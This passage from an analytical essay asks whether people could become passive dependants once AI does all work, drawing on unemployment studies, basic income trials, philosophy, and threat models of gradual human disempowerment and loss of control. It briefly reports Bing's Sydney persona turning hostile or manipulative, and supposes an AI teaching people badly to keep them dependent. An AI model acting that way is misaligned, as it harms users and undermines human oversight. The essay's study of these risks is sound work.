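As an invented example, suppose a degree costs $60,000 in fees and lost wages and raises a graduate's pay by $6,000 a year. Ignoring interest, it takes ten years to pay for itself. If someone who would graduate in 2030 expects machines to take over the work in 2050, the median date in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts, the degree would bring them $120,000 in extra pay. If they expect it in 2036, as Cotra's forecast suggests, it would bring only $36,000, which is less than the degree costs, so they are better off not enrolling.

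If students believe the earlier date and the later one turns out to be right, the profession loses up to 14 years of recruits whom machines would not have displaced. The resulting shortage of skilled people would give companies a stronger reason to automate, so the forecast could help bring about what it predicted.

A shortage would also push up wages. If the degree then raised pay by $10,000 a year, six years of work would cover its cost, and some students would come back. This correction is slow because training takes years, and it depends on employers continuing to hire beginners. Employers face the same calculation as students, because they usually lose money on a beginner at first and recover it later. If AI can already do the simple tasks that beginners used to learn from, employers also save money at once by not hiring them. The employers' future managers may then have to supervise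 work they never did themselves.

University enrolment could help show whether people are losing abilities, but a fall in one subject would be weak evidence. Students might avoid computer science because they expect AI to write all the code, or because this year's graduates are struggling to find jobs. If they study nursing or engineering instead, they are still learning something difficult, and society may be better off. A decline across most subjects at once would be stronger evidence, if it included subjects in which machines are still weak and happened while graduates could still find well-paid work.

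The calculation also assumes that people learn only for the money. Millions still study chess, although computers have beaten the best players for decades, so there is good reason to doubt that people would stop learning altogether. But far fewer are likely to study power grids or tax law for pleasure.

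## Would people without necessary work become passive?

The other half of the fifth premise is that people lose their drive once machines provide for them. People who study chess for pleasure are some evidence against this. In an essay in Zimmer, Wallach and colleagues' *Closing Thoughts*, the computer scientist Michael Dyer thinks humanity might end up like the Eloi in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895), who play in the sunshine like children while another species, the Morlocks, runs the machines. Dyer also expects only the best-educated and richest fifth of people to escape depression, anxiety and ennui as machines take over their jobs, but this figure is a guess.

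Stated precisely enough to test, the premise is that most people who could live comfortably without working would stop setting themselves difficult goals and acting on them. This is different from working less. Someone who leaves an office job to bring up three children or restore a boat earns less but is hardly passive. In the society Lee describes, by contrast, a person who follows orders from an earpiece all day may never set a goal. And if people without work give up because they are hungry or ashamed, we learn little about people who are comfortable and whose neighbours don't work either.

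### What people need besides comfort

The American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan take a more hopeful view of human nature in self-determination theory, which they have developed since the 1970s. They hold that people are active and curious by default, and stay that way as long as they can satisfy three psychological needs. These are autonomy, the sense of acting by choice and for reasons they accept; competence, the sense of being effective and getting better at something difficult; and relatedness, or connection to others.

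The theory grew out of experiments on how pay affects motivation. In 1971 Deci gave 24 students a block puzzle and secretly timed how long they kept playing with it when he left the room. He then paid half of them a dollar for each pattern they solved. After he stopped paying, those students spent less of their free time on the puzzle than they had before he offered any money, while the others spent slightly more. In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 experiments on rewards and found that people who expected money for an enjoyable task were generally less interested in it afterwards. If pay can weaken people's wish to do something, they must have had another reason for doing it.

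These tasks were pleasant and took minutes, and hardly anyone does unpleasant work such as unblocking drains for fun. That matters less in this scenario because machines would do the unpleasant work.

People who had every comfort but whose abilities were of no use to anyone could still feel competent, because competence, as Deci and Ryan define it, doesn't have to be useful. A climber feels competent on a cliff even if a helicopter could reach the top in two minutes. Deci and Ryan's theory therefore predicts that comfortable people will keep taking up challenges if they can choose them, find them neither too easy nor impossible, and share them with others. It predicts listlessness if machines interfere with these conditions, for example by finishing every job a person starts, or by deciding what is good for people, as Yampolskiy's self-driving car does when it takes its passenger to the gym.

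Being useful may still matter. Frank Martela and Ryan tested whether people also need the sense of doing good for others. They concluded that this sense makes people happier, but that lacking it doesn't harm them in the way loneliness or helplessness does. If so, people without useful work would be less happy, but not necessarily passive. However, nearly all the people in this research lived in societies that still needed their work.

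### When a whole village lost its work

The best-known evidence that people without necessary work become passive comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village that depended on one textile factory. The factory closed at the start of the Depression, and unemployment affected about three-quarters of the village's families, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*.

*Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933) reports that the villagers read less in their free time. Loans from the workers' library fell by 49 per cent between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had added to its stock and stopped charging. The men passed the time aimlessly. When the researchers asked them to write down what they did each hour, one man filled a gap with "in the meantime midday comes around". The researchers also watched the main street from a window and counted how often people stopped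 on their way. Two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice, compared with about a sixth of the women.

Many of the women had lost factory jobs too, but they still had meals to cook and clothes to mend, and they didn't lose their sense of time. They still wanted to return to the factory, and not only for the money. This contrast is the book's strongest support for the premise, because husbands and wives were equally poor but their families still needed the work the wives did every day. But the men had also lost their standing as breadwinners, which could account for some of the difference.

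Jahoda and colleagues classed 70 per cent of the village's families as resigned, 23 per cent as unbroken and 7 per cent as broken. Resigned families kept their homes in order, looked after their children and had moments of contentment, but they made no plans and expected nothing. Apart from the hunger, their lives were close to passive dependence.

The effects of unemployment are hard to separate from those of hunger. Families were living on about a quarter of normal wages, and some reportedly ate cats. *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932) gives average monthly incomes of 34 schillings for unbroken villagers, 30 for resigned ones and 23 for broken ones. These figures could mean that poverty wore people down or that energetic people found more money. Some of the most energetic villagers had probably left before the researchers came, since 47 of the 60 people who emigrated were under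 forty.

Ninety years later, the regional employment service ran something like the reverse experiment in the same place. From 2020 to 2024, it guaranteed a job to everyone in the municipality who had been out of work for a year or close to it. Nobody who was offered a job after the two months of training turned it down, although they could have stayed on benefits. In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) studied a first cohort of 62 people. They randomly assigned one group to start four months after the other, then compared the two while only the first was working. Those with jobs reported much more structure in their days, more activity and social contact, and a stronger sense of shared purpose and of recognition from others. These gains largely lasted into later years. But participants also gained money, because the jobs paid more than benefits.

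*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) tested the effects of work and money separately among 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. The law there bars refugees from formal jobs, and people in the study spent about eight waking hours a day on leisure such as napping or sitting idle. Some got a part-time job for two months, walking round their part of the camp and recording what their neighbours were doing. Others got the same money without the job, and a control group got only a small fee for answering surveys. The job raised scores on an index of mental well-being by 0.21 points. Money alone raised them by 0.06, which could be chance. About two-thirds of the workers were willing to do another week for nothing. Most of those would also have turned down about $2.50, as much as the average participant had in savings, for an easier activity in order to keep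 working.

This is the cleanest evidence that work can benefit people in ways that money can't. But the refugees had fled ethnic cleansing, nearly four in five qualified as depressed, and they had little else to do in the camp. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying their results to other settings.

The job is also a strange example of necessary work, because the researchers created it for the experiment. Workers seem to have benefited most from feeling more valuable to their families. People in an automated society might therefore get the same benefit from tasks the economy doesn't need, as long as their families and neighbours took those tasks seriously.

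### When money arrives without work

Unemployment takes away both work and income, whereas a windfall lets people choose how much to work. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, followed about 200,000 Swedish lottery players of working age and compared people who had the same odds but won different amounts. A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, cut the winner's yearly earnings by 5.5 per cent of the average. The drop, which came mostly from working fewer hours, began at once and lasted more than ten years. Winners were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation, and they earned less from self-employment, so there is no sign that many used the money to start businesses.

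A million kronor was about six years of median disposable income, too little for most winners to retire on. Monthly payments are closer to what people would live on in an automated economy, whoever funded them.

In the OpenResearch trial in the United States, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and another 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment was worth 40 per cent of the average participant's household income. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that people who received it worked one to two hours a week less than the others and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job.

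The extra time went mainly into leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in the time people spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Recipients showed more interest in starting a business but didn't measurably start more of them. Their well-being rose in the first year and then fell back to the level of the comparison group. One would expect different results if people had many projects that only a lack of money held back.

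However, the averages hide large differences between people. Participants' time diaries show an average drop in work of 1.4 hours a week, or only 12 minutes a day, but Vivalt and colleagues think most of it came from people who stopped working altogether. If all of it came from the 4.1 per cent who stopped, each of them gained about 34 hours a week (1.4 ÷ 0.041). These few people matter most for the premise, and the averages don't show what they did with the extra time.

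Recipients were more active at home in some ways than the time diaries suggest. Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*, found that parents who received the $1,000 spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely. *New Research* also describes some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important.

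In DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, 122 people in Germany received €1,200 a month for three years from 2021. They were workers aged 21 to 40 who took home between €1,100 and €2,600 a month, according to the Frankfurt School (2025). The Brussels Times' *Those receiving basic income do not work less* reports that 90 per cent of them worked an average of 40 hours a week, much like people without the payment. In an interview for UBIE's *Debunking the social hammock myth*, Jürgen Schupp, one of the researchers, said recipients' mental health improved by about a third of a standard deviation. They also felt more autonomous and spent more time with friends.

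The American and German results may not conflict. Sinar Daily's *Universal basic income does not stop people working* (2025) reports that the German trial had 107 recipients and a comparison group of 1,580. Assuming weekly hours have a standard deviation of 10, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about two hours either way, so the trial could easily have missed a drop as small as the American one. Many other trials were also small. In 30 randomised American trials covered by *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points on average, but only four of the 30 had at least 500 recipients.

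The monthly payments in these trials were all temporary. Someone who gave up a career for three years of payments would have to find another job afterwards, so the trials probably understate how many people would stop working if the money came for life. Recipients also had friends who worked and who respected them for working, and nobody has run a trial in which the neighbours were free to stop working too.

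### Retired people and young men

Retirement comes closer to a life without necessary work, because it can last for decades and carries no shame. Peter Eibich, in *Understanding the Effect of Retirement on Health* (2015), compared Germans just below and just above the ages at which pension rules encourage retirement. He found that retirement improved mental health, and that retirees slept and exercised more. But Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis, in *Mental Retirement* (2010), found that people in their early sixties did worse on memory tests in countries whose pension systems led more of them to retire early. This is some reason to think an undemanding life exercises the mind less, though countries differ in many other ways.

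Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in *Changing Identity: Retiring from Unemployment* (2014) that long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with life when they retired, although they had no job before or after. People who retired from a job showed no such increase. The unemployed people had apparently suffered because they weren't doing what society expected of them, and that expectation ended when they retired. Andrew Clark's *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003) supports this explanation, since unemployed people in Britain were less unhappy where more people around them were also out of work.

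Much of the misery in Marienthal may therefore have come from being jobless in a world that expected men to have jobs. In a society without that expectation, people would probably mind idleness less, which would make them happier but also give them one less reason to find something to do.

Pensioners are a poor guide to people who have never worked, because they bring skills, friends and habits from a whole career. Mark Aguiar, Mark Bils, Kerwin Charles and Erik Hurst studied a younger group in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2017). After 2000, working hours fell more among American men aged 21 to 30 than among older men. Time diaries from 2004 to 2015 show that the young men spent most of their extra leisure on video games and other recreational computing. Aguiar and colleagues estimate that better games and computers reduced the young men's working hours by 1.5 to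 3 per cent. Over the same years, young men didn't report becoming less happy, though more of them lived with their parents.

Playing games instead of working isn't obviously passive. A player who spends months learning to beat a difficult opponent sets goals and pursues them hard. But the game's designers chose the obstacles, and little outside the game changes when the player wins.

### Difficulty that people choose

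The philosopher Bernard Suits thought games could fill a life. In *The Grasshopper* (1978) he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer who only wanted the ball in the hole would carry it there by hand. Suits then imagined a society in which machines do all the work and nobody lacks anything, and argued that anything people chose to do there would be a game. Someone who built a house by hand when a perfect one was instantly available would be doing it for the difficulty. People could never run out of things to do, because they could make any task hard again.

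Suits's main character, the Grasshopper, raises the best objection to his own view. He fears that most people don't find life worth living unless they believe they are doing something useful. If carpenters learned that the houses they built were only moves in a game, they might stop building. Chess players know their moves are useless and play anyway, but most of them also have a job or a family that needs them.

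Robert Nozick also thought people want to do things, not merely feel as if they had done them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank and believed it was real. He expected most people to refuse to use it. If he was right, comfort alone would leave people restless, which counts against the premise that they would become passive. However, passive dependants could have more than the people in the tank, since their gardens and children would be real.

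However, people who refuse the machine may only be refusing change. Felipe De Brigard, in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), asked people to suppose that they had been living in such a machine all along and could now leave it for their real life. Nearly half chose to stay, even when they knew nothing about that real life. Attachment to the life they already had can explain this choice, which a simple preference for reality can't. People born into passive dependence might be just as attached to it.

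John Danaher welcomes the end of work in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), because he thinks most jobs make people's lives worse. He worries more about machines taking over everything else, which could leave people merely receiving what machines do for them. People could merge with machines to keep up with them. Danaher prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which people put their effort into games, crafts and other pursuits whose stakes they set themselves, with or without computers. He argues that the skills, friendships and moral choices in such a life would be real, even if nobody's survival depended on the outcome.

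The problem is that if people withdraw from running the world to play games, someone or something else will run it, including the power supply and the laws that the games depend on. Kaczynski's good shepherds also provide wholesome hobbies, and a visitor might not be able to tell their subjects from Danaher's utopians. The utopians are better off than those subjects only if they chose this life and can change it, and being good at games doesn't give them that power.

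Nick Bostrom goes further in *Deep Utopia* (2024) and asks what would be left if machines made hobbies pointless as well. People exercise partly to stay healthy, but a pill might do that better. They browse in shops to find what suits them, but an AI that knew them well could choose for them. A robot might bring up a child better than a parent could. Bostrom answers that people could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences, do things for their own sake and take on artificial purposes. Some purposes would also survive because they require a particular person. If a grandmother wants her grandson to visit, a robot can't go in his place.

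But Bostrom also assumes technology that can change what people want, which undermines the artificial purposes. Someone who uses it to acquire an enthusiasm for mountaineering can also use it to remove that enthusiasm when climbing becomes unpleasant. If others control the technology, they can give people whatever purposes suit them, or none. The grandson's purpose is less vulnerable, because his grandmother's wish remains even if his own desires change.

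### Busy people without a say

Private agency is people's capacity to set and pursue goals in their own lives, such as raising a child, winning a tournament or growing dahlias. Public agency is a say in how society runs, including what the machines build and who gets it. Projects, games and families can sustain private agency without giving anyone public agency. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", Vashti keeps busy but can't get a smaller bed, because beds are the same size all over the world and changing that would mean altering the Machine.

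Some evidence from Marienthal suggests that public agency fades sooner than private agency. Most families there had a small plot of land, and many grew carnations and dahlias where they could have planted potatoes, because people also need "something for the soul". But the Social Democratic Party lost a third of its local members between 1927 and 1931, although membership cost unemployed people almost nothing. Its serious newspaper lost 60 per cent of its subscribers between 1927 and 1930. A more entertaining paper lost only 27 per cent, although it cost more than twice the serious paper's special rate for unemployed people. The village park ran wild, though nearly everyone had time to weed it. Anonymous letters accusing neighbours of working while on benefits rose from 9 in two years to 28 in the next two, and three-quarters of the later accusations were unfounded.

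Poverty may also explain this. Or the villagers may have reasonably concluded that no local party could reopen the factory, in which case giving up on politics wouldn't show that they had lost their drive.

Rich people who did not need to work have often taken an active part in public life. British members of Parliament received no regular salary until 1911, so for a long time men with private incomes did much of the governing. Freedom from work gave them time for politics, but they also owned much of the country and had a great deal to protect. Citizens living on transfer payments might have as much free time but far less influence.

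Jobs also teach people skills they can use in politics. Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady, in *Voice and Equality* (1995), found that Americans who practised skills such as running meetings and giving talks, whether at work, in church or in clubs, were more active in politics. Without jobs, people would lose one place to practise these skills. They could still practise them in churches and clubs, provided members did tasks such as keeping the accounts themselves instead of leaving them to a machine.

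A lively population could therefore still be powerless, and might not feel deprived. Autonomy, in Deci and Ryan's sense, concerns a person's own actions, and people can choose their friends, hobbies and careers under a government they can't remove. Many citizens of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates already live well under such governments. Self-determination theory gives no reason to expect that people who meet all three needs in their private lives will also seek power.

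Some people would stay active in public life even without necessary work. In today's democracies, only a small minority join parties or organise campaigns, yet they sometimes win rights for millions who take no part. The same could happen in an automated society even if most people lost interest in public life, because among millions of people there would almost certainly be a few thousand determined campaigners. Their success would depend less on their energy than on having votes that counted, courts willing to rule against the powerful, or something the system still needed from them.

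## Could people take the work and the decisions back?

The final premise in the case for passive dependence is that the dependence would last. A few thousand determined campaigners could change an automated society only if change were still possible.

Taking back the decisions is a different task from taking back the work. People who had forgotten how to farm or make chips might still change what the machines were used for, as long as the machines kept running in the meantime. Kaczynski's warning that switching off the machines would amount to suicide applies to taking back the work. It applies to taking back the decisions only if whoever currently makes them can threaten to stop the work.

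Four things could stop people from taking back the work and the decisions. Rivals might overtake any country that tried, people might have lost the necessary knowledge, the systems might be too complex to take over, and people might no longer want to.

### Rivals who don't wait

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to penalise countries as well as firms for keeping people involved. If some countries give up part of the benefit of AI to keep their institutions responsive to citizens, the most powerful economies may be the ones where citizens have the least say.

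Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size, and one insists on human approval for important decisions, which cuts its growth from 5 per cent a year to 3. After 50 years its rival's economy is 2.6 times as large. If AI raised growth to 30 per cent in the rival and 20 per cent in the cautious country, the same gap would open in 12 years.

A country with a smaller economy needn't lose its independence, though. Canada's economy is less than a tenth the size of America's, and Canadians still govern themselves. Competition is much harder on firms than on states, because a firm that loses its customers closes, while states rarely disappear. Having a smaller economy becomes dangerous to a country when a richer rival can use its wealth to conquer it, or when investors can leave.

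David Duvenaud told Wiblin that politicians would keep promising human oversight and failing to deliver it. Frustrated voters would replace the party in power, but the next one would face the same foreign competition and could do no better. He added that nobody ever held a referendum on building nuclear weapons. In fact, Swiss voters rejected a ban on them in 1962, though Switzerland later gave up the idea of building them. Many other countries could have built nuclear weapons but haven't, although some rely on an ally that did.

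Tom Davidson is more hopeful. A coup or a violent takeover might leave no time to respond, but he thinks people would see a gradual loss of influence as it happened, understand it better than anyone can today and have powerful AI to help them. He would therefore leave most of the work on this problem until later. He also points out that the few countries and companies that matter would face the same choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

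A simple game shows why repetition helps. Two countries each get 3 points a year if both keep people in control, and 1 point if neither does. A country that hands everything to AI while the other holds back gets 5 points, but the other does the same from the next year onwards. If a country values each year at δ times the year before, keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it when

3 ≥ 5 × (1 − δ) + 1 × δ, or δ ≥ 0.5

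Most governments probably care about next year at least half as much as this one. But if cheating stays hidden for five years, they have to care about next year at least 87% as much as this one for the agreement to hold. If a five-year lead is enough to win outright, the agreement may fail however patient both sides are.

Cooperation therefore depends on inspection, and Davidson himself describes how inspection could fail. One country's AI could vouch for a second country's AI only after examining that AI's code and training data. The second country wouldn't allow this, because it couldn't be sure the inspecting AI would keep its secrets.

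David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that leaders would be patient. Each leader who traded later control for a century of power would put pressure on the others to do the same, because anyone who falls behind now may lose the influence needed to protect the future. Krueger thinks the race to build AI already works this way.

He also thinks leaders could fail to agree on how to share the gains from cooperating. Suppose an agreement is worth 100 points in total. One side believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning the race and demands 70 points. The other believes its chance is 50 per cent and demands 50. The demands add up to 120, so they reach no agreement, although both sides would have gained from one.

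How much time people have depends partly on how fast organisations adopt AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. They see existing institutions as a source of stability but also as needing serious reform. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want it to become central.

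If they are right, parliaments and courts have longer to adapt than forecasts of AI's abilities suggest. That supports Davidson on timing, but the extra time helps only if people can still act. In the simple version of Restrepo's model, with compute doubling every year, a general strike could go from crippling the economy to barely affecting it in about seven years. A parliament could spend that long on a single reform. Duvenaud wants better forecasting, government and coordination in place before people lose their influence. His argument is stronger here because, although a slow decline is easier to notice, people lose the power to reverse it while they wait.

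### Knowledge that nobody kept

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. A plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s and then shut down the production line. The government needed more Fogbank when it decided to refurbish one type of warhead. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process, and that almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left.

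The agency built a new plant and tried to repeat the old process, but the product was wrong. According to a 2009 article in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, the old process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, though the original workers hadn't known that. Modern suppliers cleaned the ingredient more thoroughly, which removed the impurity. The engineers eventually worked this out and made Fogbank again, but the problems delayed the warheads by at least a year and added nearly $70 million to the cost.

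The United States lost this knowledge in about two decades, although it cared a great deal about its warheads and no machine had taken over the work. Better records might not have been enough, because they couldn't have included a fact that nobody knew. This supports Timothy Lee's worry about restarting chip factories from textbooks. But the engineers did succeed, with help that included trained chemists, working laboratories and the original material in old warheads. Losing one recipe is an expensive nuisance when the related skills and equipment survive, but a society that had stopped training chemists would be in far more trouble.

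Suppose a country needs a million people to run its power grid and only a thousand still know how. If each expert can train five others every four years, the number of experts grows sixfold in that time and passes a million after 16 years. Starting with ten thousand would cut this to 12 years. If no experts are left, the country has to rediscover the work as the Fogbank engineers did, but for every part of the grid at once. Keeping a small group of experts is therefore much more valuable than enlarging it.

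AI could speed this up. A system that had run the grid for decades would have learned things about it that no engineer had written down, and it could teach millions of people at once. But people would then rely on the system they wanted to replace. If its owner preferred them to stay dependent, an obedient AI would teach them badly or not at all.

### Systems too complex to take over

Kulveit and colleagues expect complexity to weaken people's control even where the formal rules remain in place. AI that drafts and interprets laws might produce laws that suit machines but that no citizen could understand without AI. Oversight boards would still meet, but they would need other AI systems to explain what they were overseeing.

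Taking over a complicated system is hard even when people built it. In April 2018 TSB, a medium-sized British bank, moved about five million customers from the computers of its former owner, Lloyds, to its own system. It had planned the move for years, and the people who ran the old system were still at work. Many customers couldn't use their accounts, and the bank needed until December to get back to normal, even though every other bank in the country was working. Regulators later fined TSB £48.65 million.

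However, people can direct a system without being able to run it. Nobody understands the whole economy, yet central banks change interest rates and voters notice when hospital queues get longer. Complexity is therefore a strong obstacle to taking back the work but a weaker one to taking back the decisions. It threatens people's control over decisions when they can't tell whether the machines have done what they asked.

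Designers also have some control over complexity. A system with 200 parts, each of which may affect any other, has 19,900 pairs that could interact. If designers group the parts into ten units of 20, so that parts interact only within their unit and each unit affects the others only as a whole, the number falls to 1,945. People could then study or replace one unit at a time. Kulveit and colleagues propose a related rule that AI systems, or what they produce, should be understandable enough for people to navigate fields such as law and science on their own. Such limits can reduce efficiency, since the best-performing design may be one that nobody can divide up.

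### Ideas that no longer ruin their hosts

People might also stop wanting control. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as things that spread or die out like species. Until now, ideas and customs have needed people to carry them on, which limited the harm they could do. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members don't have children, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and now have only a handful. A society that stopped planting crops would have disappeared much faster.

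Machines could remove this limit. If they bring in the harvest, a society that believes people should leave everything to machines can still eat. AI systems might also keep an idea going by passing it to one another. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became hostile or manipulative. Users posted the conversations and newspapers wrote about them, so the character entered the text used to train later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm has been small, but the character survives partly because models can easily reproduce it.

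Davidson replies that people will still choose what to read and watch, and will have the money to pay for it. He adds that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy those who flourish. Jan Kulveit objects that culture shapes what people want. He gives the example of people in India and Pakistan who have almost no money but influence political debate among Americans through anonymous accounts. Davidson responds that people will own the AI systems that produce culture.

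The decline of smoking fits Davidson's account, though it was slow. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to about 12 per cent in 2022, even though a rich industry fought the change. But a smoker's cough is easier to notice than a neighbour's loss of political influence, especially if the neighbour is healthy and cheerful. Copying people who flourish would therefore probably protect private lives better than it would protect people's say in public affairs. Kulveit and colleagues describe something similar among Indigenous peoples in North America, who have little influence in the states around them although their art and traditions are in some ways livelier than ever.

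Culture could also change back. If ideas no longer ruin the societies that hold them, a society could embrace a movement for self-government as safely as a belief in leaving everything to machines. More kinds of culture would be possible, but passive ones would have no special advantage unless something else favoured them, such as companies that profit from passive customers or rulers who prefer quiet citizens.

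### People who turn technology down

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, are the best-known people who limit technology by choice. Each local congregation, usually a few dozen families, decides whether to accept a technology by asking how it would affect the community. Many Amish refuse to own cars but will hire a driver. Their population has grown from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 now, because they have large families and most of their children join the church. This growth happened inside one of the most competitive economies in the world, so groups that resist a technology don't always lose out to those that adopt it.

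But other people protect the Amish and trade with them. The United States defends their land, and its Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that Wisconsin couldn't force Amish children to stay at school after the eighth grade. The Amish sell furniture and food to outsiders and use modern hospitals. In parts of Pennsylvania, rising land prices have pushed many of them out of farming and into workshops. In a civilisation run by AI, a similar group would need a state that still respected its property. It would also need customers for its goods, unless it produced everything for itself.

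Duvenaud told Wiblin that the neighbours of the Amish can also relax because differences in birth rates don't matter much over 50 or even 100 years. The Amish population doubles about every 20 years. At that rate, 400,000 people would become 13 million in a century and 410 million in two. A government that shared out scarce land among people who produced nothing it needed might object to such growth much sooner.

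Amish farmers would cope better than most people if the machines stopped. But they couldn't run a chip factory, and they don't try to govern the country around them. A group like theirs could preserve its own way of life without helping anyone else take back the work or the decisions.

Whole countries are less sheltered from competition. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes how Japan, which had made large numbers of firearms in the sixteenth century, moved back towards using swords. Historians dispute how far it did so. In any case, Japan faced little foreign competition for two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853.

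### What the remedies would cost

Most proposed remedies deal with one part of the problem. The table matches five of them to the premises they would block.

| Remedy | Premise it would block | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring human influence | None directly, but early warning makes it less likely that the condition lasts | Organisations learn to improve the figures instead of the reality |
| Reserving decisions for people | People do not direct the systems | Slower decisions and lost output |
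| Keeping skills in practice | People lose their skills, and the condition lasts | Pay for work that machines do better |
| Spreading ownership of AI | People do not direct the systems, but only if owners have a real vote | Heavy taxes, or large gifts from present owners |
| AI advisers for individuals | People do not direct the systems | More dependence on AI |

None of these stops machines from becoming able to do all the work. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work in important sectors. This would weaken the second premise, that human work loses its economic importance, though the work would then matter partly because the government had chosen to pay for it.

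Kulveit and colleagues would measure influence by counting AI's share of national income separately from those of labour and capital. They would also track how many major business decisions AI makes, how much it spends without supervision and how complicated new laws are. Such figures are easy to fake, since a company can say that a manager made a decision when the manager only signed it. A drill would be harder to fake, and a city could hold one by having people run its benefits office without AI for a week to see what went wrong.

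Reserving decisions for people works only if the decisions are few. An official who works 2,000 hours a year can spend ten minutes on each of 12,000 decisions. If the department's AI systems make 12 million, the official can review one in a thousand. People could more realistically keep decisions about aims, budgets, the use of force and who may retrain the AI. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because the more a rule reduces output, the more companies gain by evading it. That favours rules about aims over requiring a person to approve every loan.

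Keeping skills alive looks cheap. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars, then brought the training back about a decade later, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. Suppose a country paid 10,000 people in each of 100 fields to practise for 39 days a year, roughly what the US National Guard asks of its part-time soldiers. At $300 a day, this would cost $11.7 billion a year, or 0.04 per cent of a $30 trillion economy. The equipment would cost more. Making the practice realistic would be harder, since people who rehearse only for failures that someone has thought of may miss an unforeseen one like Fogbank.

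Davidson suggests a way to spread ownership that wouldn't depend on a new budget every year. The state would tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. An income of $20,000 a year at a 5 per cent return would require $400,000 per person, or $136 trillion for 340 million Americans. That is most of what American households own today, but it would be about 8 per cent of their wealth if that wealth grew tenfold.

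On its own, this would strengthen the third premise, because it guarantees that people receive what they need. People who lived on investments but never voted on them would still be passive dependants, though better protected against hunger. Ownership would block the fourth premise only if people could use their shares to change what the companies did. A later parliament could also repeal the scheme, though millions of people with accounts to lose would defend it strongly while they still had votes.

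AI advisers would help people handle complexity as well as keep control. Kulveit and colleagues want AI delegates that can argue for a person's interests and keep pace with other AI systems. Someone with a single adviser cannot easily tell whether it is loyal. Suppose an adviser misses a given danger one time in five. Two advisers that fail independently would both miss it only one time in 25, but if they run on the same model, the second would catch almost nothing that the first missed. People would need advisers from rival suppliers, and would have to listen to them. One participant in the debate with Davidson asked why political leaders so often choose bad advisers now, when better ones are available.

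Reserving decisions about aims for people and keeping a few thousand human experts in each field seem the most worthwhile measures, because neither would put a country far behind its rivals. A country would need both, since experts can't correct a problem without authority, and people with authority won't notice it without experts.

### What governments have promised so far

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is used for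 good. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this while Britain holds its presidency in 2027.

Burnham was responding to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. In the passage quoted in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the institute says that companies now use AI to build their next models, that there is evidence this speeds up development, and that how far this will go is highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

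The guardrails are mainly about AI that escapes control or falls into the wrong hands. They don't define the "we" whose wishes AI should follow. A country could meet all four while a few owners directed its machines and everyone else lived on payments. Burnham came closer to addressing this problem when he said that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future.

The United States and China have agreed on less. After a summit in Washington in September, they said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks on AI in November, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. Xi Jinping urged safeguards there and Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that when the two met again in Shenzhen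 in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

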